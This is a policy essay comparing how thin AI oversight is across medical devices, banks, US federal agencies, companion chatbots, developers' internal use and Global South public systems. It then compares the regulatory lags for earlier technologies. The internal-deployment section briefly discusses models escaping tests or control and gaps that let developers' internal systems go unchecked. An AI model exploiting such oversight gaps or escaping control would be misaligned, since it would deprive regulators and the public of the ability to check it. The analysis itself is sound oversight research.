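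Announcements of new posts have been the most persistent reason for overestimating oversight staff. In December 2023 the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement the AI Act, according to Voss, and by July 2026 the two enforcement teams had 72 people in total. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June 2024. Six months later it had about 85, and it did not pass 140 until 2026. Recording the announced figure as a headcount would hide the shortage in 2024 and almost all the growth since.

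## Finding where oversight is thinnest

A national total mixes closely supervised uses of AI with uses that nobody checks. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does anyone outside the organisation know about the use?
2. Does any outside body have authority over it?
3. Does that body have the skill to judge it?
4. Has the body acted?

The order matters because a regulator can't use its powers on a system it doesn't know about, and a regulator without specialists can only read what a company sends. The first "no" is therefore more informative than the number of "yes" answers. Acting means examining, changing or stopping a particular system, so publishing guidance doesn't count.

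### Medical devices, and the medical AI that is not a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise a medical device before anyone can sell it. Its list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). For these products, the answer to all four questions is yes.

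However, the evidence behind the authorisations is often thin. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices in July 2025, of which 96% had reached the market through 510(k) clearance. This requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which usually doesn't take a clinical trial. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites an audit of 691 devices that Lin and colleagues published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. The audit found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes and patient outcomes, and found reports of randomised trials for only six devices.

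A trial isn't always necessary. For software that measures a heart chamber on a scan, comparing its measurements with specialists' may be enough. Software that changes which patients get treatment needs stronger evidence, because an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision.

Hospitals also need to test AI tools on their own patients, who may differ from those in the manufacturer's study. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that, of those using AI or other predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Those shares may have risen since.

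In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe how their organisation, Eticas, audited Robot Laura, a system used in Brazil to warn hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, the auditors found two problems among patients aged 18 to 39 that an average for all patients would have hidden. In that age group, 67.9% of the system's warnings about men were correct, compared with 39.3% of its warnings about women. The system also missed a disproportionate share of the women who were in real danger.

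Medical oversight is thinnest for generative AI. The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses it. This is hard to confirm from the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* alone, because a 2025 version left identifying devices with language-model functions to a future update. If the report is right, every generative AI tool in American hospitals is being used without a device review.

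Many of these tools need no such review. The FDA regulates only some health AI as devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and it generally doesn't regulate software that only drafts notes or handles paperwork. But a summary that leaves out an allergy can hurt a patient as badly as a misread scan. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, lists a tool for summarising clinical data among its high-impact uses of AI, according to GovExec (2026). A private hospital could use a similar tool without telling any regulator.

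### Is existing law enough for banks?

Banking is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existing law already covers many of AI's harms. US bank supervisors can inspect banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on checking models in 2011, long before ChatGPT. The guidance called for board oversight, clear policies, and validation, which includes checking a model's logic and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

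In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House that applying this guidance more broadly could build public trust in financial AI. Six months later, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors instead replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

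Bankers and lawyers disagree about how much this changed. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks must now work out for themselves how to control AI agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, replies that generative AI still needs governance and that supervisors left it out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor adds that supervisors can still find a bank's weak control of its models unsafe or unlawful.

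So existing law passes half of the test. It forbids a bank to refuse loans because of applicants' race, but someone has to test the software to discover the discrimination. Supervisors have weakened their expectations for testing conventional models and left generative AI out of them. They have the authority and can inspect a bank's records, so oversight fails at the fourth question.

Novelty is only a partial excuse, because the principle that a bank should test a tool before relying on it would not go out of date. The supervisors said in April they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. That would help them learn what banks are doing, but it would not itself check any system.

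### The US government publishes its list

Federal agencies have to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

Some of that growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase would have been about 50%. The inventory also includes tools that nobody is using yet. Where agencies gave a status, nearly 60% of the uses were in the pilot stage or earlier. Agencies had already retired about 9% of all the uses they reported.

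The most important entries are the 445 high-impact uses. The White House budget office defines the term in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025): the AI's output has to be "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies then have to do seven things:

- test the system before use
- assess its likely impact
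- monitor its performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- offer a way to appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this or stop using the system. Brookings found that their inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation, so outsiders could not confirm that the protections existed. This is not the share of unsafe systems, because an agency may have a safeguard without describing it.

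After the deadline, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which gives the positions of 15 of them.

| Position in April 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said that all the safeguards were in place, with no gap reported | Labor, Veterans Affairs |
| Had identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
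| Published an inventory that still showed gaps | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Reclassified both of its high-impact uses in operation | Energy |
| Did not rate its uses by risk | General Services Administration |
| Published no update | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation |

Only two of the 15 agencies appear to have met the deadline in full. The result would look better if counted by use, because Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. It filled in the safeguard information for the 90 it had in operation and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

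An agency that lists no high-impact AI uses may still have some. The Small Business Administration had identified none, but in September its inspector general said it needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### Waivers are rare because relabelling is easier

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. FedScoop named the Department of Energy as one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, and that waiver covered a document search tool the department did not rate as high-impact. By contrast, BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that 206 uses received year-long extensions under the previous administration's rules.

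The small number of waivers is poor evidence of compliance, because an agency that decides a use is not high-impact doesn't need a waiver for it. Agencies decided that 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not. Adding those back would raise the high-impact total by a quarter. Brookings also matched 207 systems that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and found that 32 had lost the label by 2025, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

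Some of these decisions may be right, since a tool that only searches visa records is less risky than one that recommends refusing a visa. But the definition is open to interpretation, because an official who usually follows an AI score can still say she made the decision on other grounds. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

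Homeland Security's updated AI inventory shows how a system's label can hide gaps in oversight. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department published the update almost four months late. The department downgraded a system for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. It also moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status, which can exempt a system from the safeguards. But immigration officials also retired Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants' likelihood of absconding since 2019, and the department gave one airport security tool a stricter rating.

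A directive that took effect in September now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy.

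For most federal uses, the answer to the first question is yes, although the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The second question is harder to answer. The budget office sets the rules, but each agency decides which of its own systems they cover, and even the "independent" reviewer of an impact assessment works for that agency. Agencies are also short of AI expertise. Brookings counted only 160 listings for full-time federal jobs requiring it between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. In October, an Agriculture Department official said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking AI (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

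### Companion chatbots: lawsuits came before rules

Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or romantic partners, reached the public without anything like a medical device review. Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead.

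Regulators and lawmakers followed. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. That November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured people sue.

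California's rules took effect more than three years after Character.AI launched and 22 months after the boy's death. Garcia was able to sue sooner under existing law, and the company restricted teenagers' access before the rules applied. But a lawsuit depends on a family discovering what happened. Character.AI was public, but only the company and its users could see the conversations that might have revealed a danger.

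Lawsuits are also hard to use as a measure of oversight. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so almost any number of cases would look like a huge increase.

### AI that never leaves the company that built it

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. These internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the public ones and more access to company systems. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) checked whether the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law cover such use, and found three gaps.

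The laws are unclear about which internal uses they cover. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably does apply when a company uses a model in its own operations, because it covers systems put into service "for own use". The act exempts testing before a system is put into service, so lawyers can disagree about whether it covers models that escape from a test. The California and New York laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The federal proposal would let regulators request a developer's code and model weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a system left the company.

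Oversight can also be thin between assessments. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it on company data and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company decides which changes are large enough to report. If it treats each one as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. The EU's code handles this better because it ties new assessments to changes in a model's abilities instead of fixed dates, but the developer still judges whether a change is material.

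The last gap is a lack of information, which makes the other gaps harder to fix. A regulator can demand documents only if it knows what to ask for and whom to ask. New York will require large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal systems. Both states require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use but not the test results behind them, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. In Europe, developers must give the AI Office a detailed report when they put a model on the market. For a model they keep inside the company, the office mainly receives a general description of their safety procedures.

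There is still some oversight. Regulators receive quarterly summaries, which is more than they get about most companies' use of AI. METR has examined several developers from the inside, and the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. Most internal users are trained staff. But the breaches began inside the companies and affected outsiders, so the small number of users is not a good reason to expect little harm. Regulators have also acted mainly after something went wrong.

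### Countries with hundreds of systems and few audits

Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, many of them in welfare, health, education and policing, but they often could not find out whether a system was still in use or which institution ran it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for audits of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years.

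The 20 audits come from several regions, but the 234 algorithms all come from one, so dividing 20 by 234 would not give the share that has been audited. The paper describes three published examinations of Latin American systems that meet its strict definition of an audit, or about 1% of 234. Adding the dozen or more lighter assessments by GobLab, a Chilean university group, would raise the share to roughly 6% or 7%. Both figures are rough because nobody has a complete list of systems and some of those examined may not be among the 234.

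An unpublished audit by Eticas shows how much can stay hidden. In 2019 and 2020, it examined a national system in an unnamed Latin American country that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The system's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. But the outcome it was built to predict was rare. About three children in 1,000 entered a programme that separated them from their family. At the threshold for sending alerts, the system missed about one in four of the children who did.

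The same numbers imply many false alarms. If the system flagged the riskiest 5% of all 3.9 million children, it would flag 195,000. About 11,700 of the 3.9 million would enter a separation programme, and the system would flag 73% of them, or roughly 8,500. So only about one in 23 flagged children would enter a programme. That might be acceptable if a flag led only to an offer of help, but a caseworker who had heard only the figure of 0.94 would expect far more of the flags to be correct.

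Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Eticas doesn't know whether anyone fixed the system. Authorities can also refuse auditors access, as they did when Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new AI safety institutes will not fill this gap, because their mandates cover the risks of the most advanced models, not systems already making decisions about people. They are largely right, since the British and American institutes test models and have no authority over a welfare office's risk score. But their argument is too broad to apply to every new body. The EU's AI Office can order changes to general-purpose models already on the market, though that power would not cover a risk score that a Latin American ministry built for itself.

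Eticas and Galdon Clavell also have an interest in the answer. Eticas sells audits, Galdon Clavell leads an association of auditors, and the paper's main proposal is that development banks and charities should require independent evaluations of the AI they fund. This doesn't make the count wrong, and the paper lists the cases behind it. Its strongest evidence that money matters is Brazil's national AI plan, which commits about $4.25 billion, less than 0.5% of it for oversight and governance.

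Institutions may be checking their AI tools even when few audits are published. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools for schools in a large public education system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other looks for early signs of learning difficulties in their speech. Both gave promising results, but neither went into wide use because the institution lacked, among other things, staff to help the children the tools identified and legal clearance to share data. The first author works for the Philippine education department's AI research centre, so this was internal control rather than outside oversight, but it stopped the tools from spreading faster than people could supervise them.

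### Ranking the cases

The table lists the cases from thinnest oversight to thickest, ordered mainly by how early in the four questions their answers fail.

| Use of AI | Known outside? | Outside authority? | Skill? | Action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector systems in much of the Global South | Often not | Seldom | Scarce | A few audits and a court ruling |
| AI inside the companies that build it | Only what companies disclose | Partial and disputed | A few small teams | Questions after incidents |
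| Generative tools in US hospitals | Seldom | Mostly outside device law | Yes, at the FDA | No device authorised |
| Generative AI in US banks | Examiners can look | Yes | Uncertain | Left out of the 2026 guidance |
| US federal high-impact uses | Mostly, through inventories | Weak, as agencies classify their own systems | Short of specialists | Some systems changed or retired |
| Companion chatbots | The product, but not the conversations | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, after deaths |
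| Conventional models in US banks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under looser guidance since April 2026 |
| AI medical devices in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before sale |

The top and bottom of this ranking are more certain than the middle. For example, someone who gives more weight to outside authority could reasonably put federal agencies above banks, because a bank cannot decide whether its supervisor may inspect it.

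The ranking measures how thin oversight is, not how much is needed. A model that a developer uses internally might affect very few people on most days but cause enormous damage if it escaped control, whereas a welfare score can harm thousands of families a month in ways that a ministry could later correct. For anyone who considers the first risk more serious, internal use is the larger oversight gap, even though regulators know more about it than about many public-sector algorithms in poorer countries.

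Federal agencies may look worse than they should because their failures are public. Reporters could catch Homeland Security deleting its safeguards only because it had published them in January. A private hospital group with 90 high-impact tools publishes no such list, so nobody would notice if it dropped its safeguards.

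## How long earlier technologies waited for working oversight

Europe took 3 years and 8 months from ChatGPT's launch to establish working oversight of general-purpose models. Whether that is slow depends on how long oversight of other technologies took.

Anyone making the comparison should choose the technologies before looking up how well oversight of them turned out. People remember air safety because it worked, so a list drawn from memory will contain too many successes. Industrial chemicals seldom appear on such lists. When the US passed its first general law on them in 1976, about 62,000 were already on sale, and the law let them stay on sale without first requiring safety tests.

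The seven cases below have a similar bias. All are well documented, and legislators eventually passed a law for each, so technologies that never got one are missing. A fair sample would probably show longer lags.

Each case needs three dates: when the technology reached a mass market, when the first law aimed at its risks passed, and when enforcement of such a law first stopped dangerous products or practices. It also needs a measure of how widely the technology was used by the third date, because a ten-year wait matters less for a product with a few thousand users than for one with a billion.

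### Steamboats: one law failed and the next one worked

Robert Fulton started the first commercially successful steamboat service in 1807. In 1824 a boiler explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, and Congress considered a law but did not pass it. Congress passed one in 1838, after an explosion on the steamboat Moselle near Cincinnati killed 151.

The 1838 law required owners to have each steamboat inspected once a year and its boilers every six months. Mashaw (2008), a history of early American administration, explains why the inspections achieved little. An owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars for the boat and five for the boilers. The law set no qualifications for inspectors and no standard for boilers except that they be fit for use. Boats travelled through many districts, so owners could look for the most lenient inspector,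 and inspectors competed for the fees. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and six of the nine offenders had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

Congress could have written better rules with the knowledge available at the time. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to study boiler explosions, including by blowing up test boilers in a quarry. It gave Congress a draft bill with pressure tests and standards for the metal, but Congress left out almost all of the technical rules. France had enforced more sophisticated rules since 1823. Both countries had the same technology, so the speed of its development can't explain the American delay.

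In 1852 Congress tried again. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. Data on the western rivers imply fewer than 400 deaths from explosions there in 1851 and 1852 combined, so that figure may be too high, or many of the deaths may have happened in the east.

The new law put nine supervising inspectors in charge of local inspectors, who now received salaries instead of keeping the fees. They tested boilers at one and a half times their working pressure, licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke their licences. They also investigated accidents, and the supervisors published the totals every year. In 1856 the service inspected 1,122 steamers.

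A newspaper reported in 1857 that deaths had fallen from 1,571 in the five years before the law to 315 in the five years after it, a drop of 80%. But the earlier number came from press reports and the later one from inspectors. Mashaw notes that in the late 1850s the press counted nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier number to adjust for this reduces the drop to about 60%.

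Part of that drop would have happened even without the law. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found that explosions per million person-miles travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers had already fallen by 90% between 1825 and 1852, as builders improved their boilers and pumps. The 1838 law had no measurable effect on this trend.

The 1852 law did reduce explosions. Langlois and colleagues estimated what would have happened without it by projecting the earlier trend forward. The actual explosion rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 and 42% below it in 1860. Over those eight years, there were about 80 fewer explosions than projected. The law seems to have brought forward much of an improvement that was already on its way, which still saved many lives. But disasters continued. In 1865 the boilers of the Sultana exploded on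 the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died.

### Factory boilers: insurers did the inspecting

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. There, insurers started checking boilers long before any state did.

A disastrous explosion in 1854 led steam users in Manchester, England, to set up an inspection association. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. Its founders saw insurance as a reason for owners to accept inspections and as a guarantee of the inspections' quality, according to Munich Re, which now owns the company.

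Boiler insurers paid for explosions, so they saved money by preventing them. Writing for fellow insurance professionals around 1916, Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that insurers spent about half of all premiums on inspections. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, just over 10% of them dangerous. In 1915 alone, they found 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

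This system covered only the owners who bought insurance. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after 1880. The United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year.

Insurers also wrote standards that lawmakers later followed. Hartford issued its own standards in 1888, and boiler manufacturers adopted them a year later, according to the timeline of the National Board, an association of boiler inspectors. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. No state had a legal code for boilers at the time, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Massachusetts then appointed a board to write one, and the board published its rules in 1908.

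The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national boiler code, which it dates to 1915. Some manufacturers objected to the code's pressure limits, and one accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

### Medicines: three laws in 56 years

Medicines have no launch date, so the count here starts in 1879. Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 bills to regulate food and drugs between 1879 and 1906, according to *Part I*, FDA's history of its first law. This start date understates the lag, because companies had been selling worthless and poisonous remedies since long before then.

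The 1906 law concerned labels. A company could sell a remedy containing heroin if the label gave the amount, and nobody had to approve the product first. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not even forbid false claims that a drug cured a disease. Congress amended it the next year to ban such claims, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. The law still did some good, since officials seized more and more mislabelled and impure drugs in the 1920s and 1930s.

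By 1937 a stronger bill had been stuck in Congress for years. That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety. No law required safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

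The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to finding the medicine. With help from doctors and local officials, they recovered about 98% of the 240 gallons, and the remaining six gallons caused all the deaths. The agency had the staff for this work, but it had the authority to seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no legal power to ensure the recovery.

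Congress passed the bill in 1938, with a new section on drugs that created the first working check on their safety before sale. Companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the agency gained clear authority to inspect factories, according to FDA's *Part II*.

The 1938 US drug law had two weaknesses. A drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, and companies could hand out unapproved drugs for testing. Both mattered when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because there was too little evidence of its safety. Meanwhile, the company gave it to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children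 around the world. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says that at least 207 of the American patients were pregnant, and that 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

The 1938 law let Kelsey refuse to approve thalidomide, but it did not protect the 20,000 patients who were given the drug while it was still being tested. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness in its exemption for testing before release.

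The scandal also revived a bill that had begun as an attempt to lower drug prices. Congress dropped the price controls, and the version it passed in October 1962 required evidence that drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies had to report side effects, and no drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it.

The new rule also applied to old drugs, which left the FDA with a backlog of about 4,000 drugs that had been approved since 1938 and were still on the market. By 1984, 22 years after the law passed, the FDA had completed 98% of the review and concluded that about a third of the drugs approved from 1938 to 1962 did not work.

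### Cars: how much did the 1966 law contribute?

Ford launched the Model T in 1908, when Americans owned about 198,000 motor vehicles. Congress passed the first general federal law on the safety of car design in 1966, when Americans owned 94 million vehicles and 50,894 people died on the roads. The vehicle and death counts come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), which covers every year up to 2024.

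The law did not follow a single disaster. Most crashes killed one or two people, and officials and manufacturers mainly blamed drivers. That changed after the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book on dangerous car designs in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, the Senate found out, and the scandal helped the bill pass within months. Most of the first standards took effect in January 1968.

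The death rate makes it easy to reach almost any conclusion about the law.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 to 1966 | 40.59 to 5.50 | −86% |
| 1966 to 2024 | 5.50 to 1.19 | −78% |
| 1959 to 1966 | 5.17 to 5.50 | +6% |
| 1966 to 1973 | 5.50 to 4.20 | −24% |

The change in the death rate since 1966 can't by itself show what the law did, because roads, emergency care, drivers and traffic changed too. A supporter who ignored those other changes could credit the law with preventing about 142,000 American deaths in 2024, by assuming that the rate would otherwise have stayed at its 1966 level. An opponent who ignored them could extend the trend of the 58 years before 1966, which gives a rate of 0.75 in 2024, and say that the law made roads more dangerous.

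The seven-year comparisons are better evidence. The rate was rising before the law and fell quickly afterwards. From 1974, the oil crisis and lower speed limits pushed it down further. *Highway Safety 1979*, a government report, attributes the whole 39% fall since 1966 to federal standards and programmes, which overstates their effect because the oil crisis contributed to the fall.

In a 1975 article quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), the economist Sam Peltzman wrote that car safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He argued that people who feel safer drive less carefully, so more deaths among pedestrians and others offset the drop in deaths inside cars. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

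Other researchers disputed the result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took more risks, but that the benefit of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh this effect. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's model with better data and found that the laws had reduced deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behaviour.

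In a later interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask a student to redo. He still defended the theory and said his critics disputed only the size of the effect. The law very probably saved lives, though nobody has settled how many.

### Aviation: early oversight that later weakened

The first scheduled passenger airline flew in Florida in 1914 and closed within months. In 1926, when American airlines carried only a few thousand passengers a year, Congress told the Commerce Department to license pilots and certify aircraft. Industry leaders had asked for this because they doubted the public would fly without it. Federal officials issued the first licences and certificates in 1927, so oversight was in place before air travel became common.

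Congress later separated crash investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967 and became fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. Its investigators can therefore blame the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, without criticising their own employer.

The US set up a confidential reporting system for aviation after a crash that a warning from another airline might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew descended too early. Six weeks before, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn those at other airlines. Since 1976 pilots and others have been able to report mistakes to NASA in confidence, in return for some protection from penalties. NASA runs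 the system because it has no power to punish them.

All of this was in place when the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The FAA had long allowed manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work, and Boeing's employees did much of it for the new aircraft. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know enough about the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work.

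By 2017 the FAA had used delegation for decades, and flying had become far safer in that time. Delegation became dangerous when the FAA let the company with the most to gain from a quick approval judge a critical system, while the agency itself lost track of what had changed.

### Derivatives: a gap that Congress chose

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Some trade on exchanges, but banks also arrange them privately. That private market began to grow quickly after a 1981 deal between IBM and the World Bank.

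In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the US futures regulator, asked publicly whether private derivatives needed more oversight. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her. In December 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. The face value of private derivatives worldwide then grew roughly 30% a year, from about $95 trillion to more than $670 trillion by mid-2008. Face value greatly overstates what the parties could lose, but regulators had no good record of who owed what to whom.

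The insurance group AIG had used derivatives to guarantee other firms against losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, including mortgage debt, but had not set aside enough money to cover those guarantees. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to keep it from collapsing, partly because officials feared that the firms it owed would fail too.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required traders to report private derivatives to central databases. It also moved many standard contracts into clearing houses, which stand between the two sides and demand collateral from both. Reporting began at the end of 2012 and compulsory clearing in March 2013. Reporting did not become compulsory until November 2021 for the part of the market that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees.

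A regulator raised the problem two years before the exemption and ten years before the crisis, but Congress decided against oversight. The speed of the technology therefore had little to do with this lag.

### Social media and personal data: strong laws and slow cases

Europe had a data protection law in 1995, before social media existed, but its penalties were small. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The British regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law.

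The EU adopted a much stronger law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016. It has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. France's data protection authority imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google, in January 2019.

Many other cases took years. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European base usually leads the case, and for many American technology companies that country is Ireland. Campaigners complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect. More than four and a half years later, in January 2023, the Irish authority fined their owner, Meta, €390 million over those complaints.

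The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers matters such as illegal content and deceptive design, made the European Commission responsible for supervising the largest platforms. This shortened the wait, but enforcement was still slow. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the act.

### The lags compared

| Technology | Counting from | First law aimed at the risk | First working oversight | Lag | Use by then |
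|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | 1807 | 1838 | 1853 | 46 years | 1.6 billion passenger-miles a year on western rivers |
| Medicines, US | 1879 | 1906 | 1938 | 59 years | Almost universal |
| Cars, US | 1908 | 1966 | 1968 | 60 years | 101 million vehicles |
| Airlines, US | 1914 | 1926 | 1927 | 13 years | Thousands of passengers a year |
| Private derivatives, US | 1981 | 2010 | 2013 | 32 years | Around $700 trillion in face value worldwide |
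| Personal data on social media, EU | 2006 | 2016 | 2019 | 13 years | 2.3 billion Facebook users a month worldwide |

The table omits factory boilers because private insurers were inspecting them decades before any state had a code. The social media count starts when Facebook opened to the general public. For the risks that the Digital Services Act covers, the first fine came 19 years later.

Several of these lags would change a lot with different dates. If seizures under the 1906 law count as working oversight, the lag for medicines falls from 59 years to under 30. Air travel became a mass market only in the 1930s, so if its launch is strictly dated from then, oversight came first and the lag is negative.

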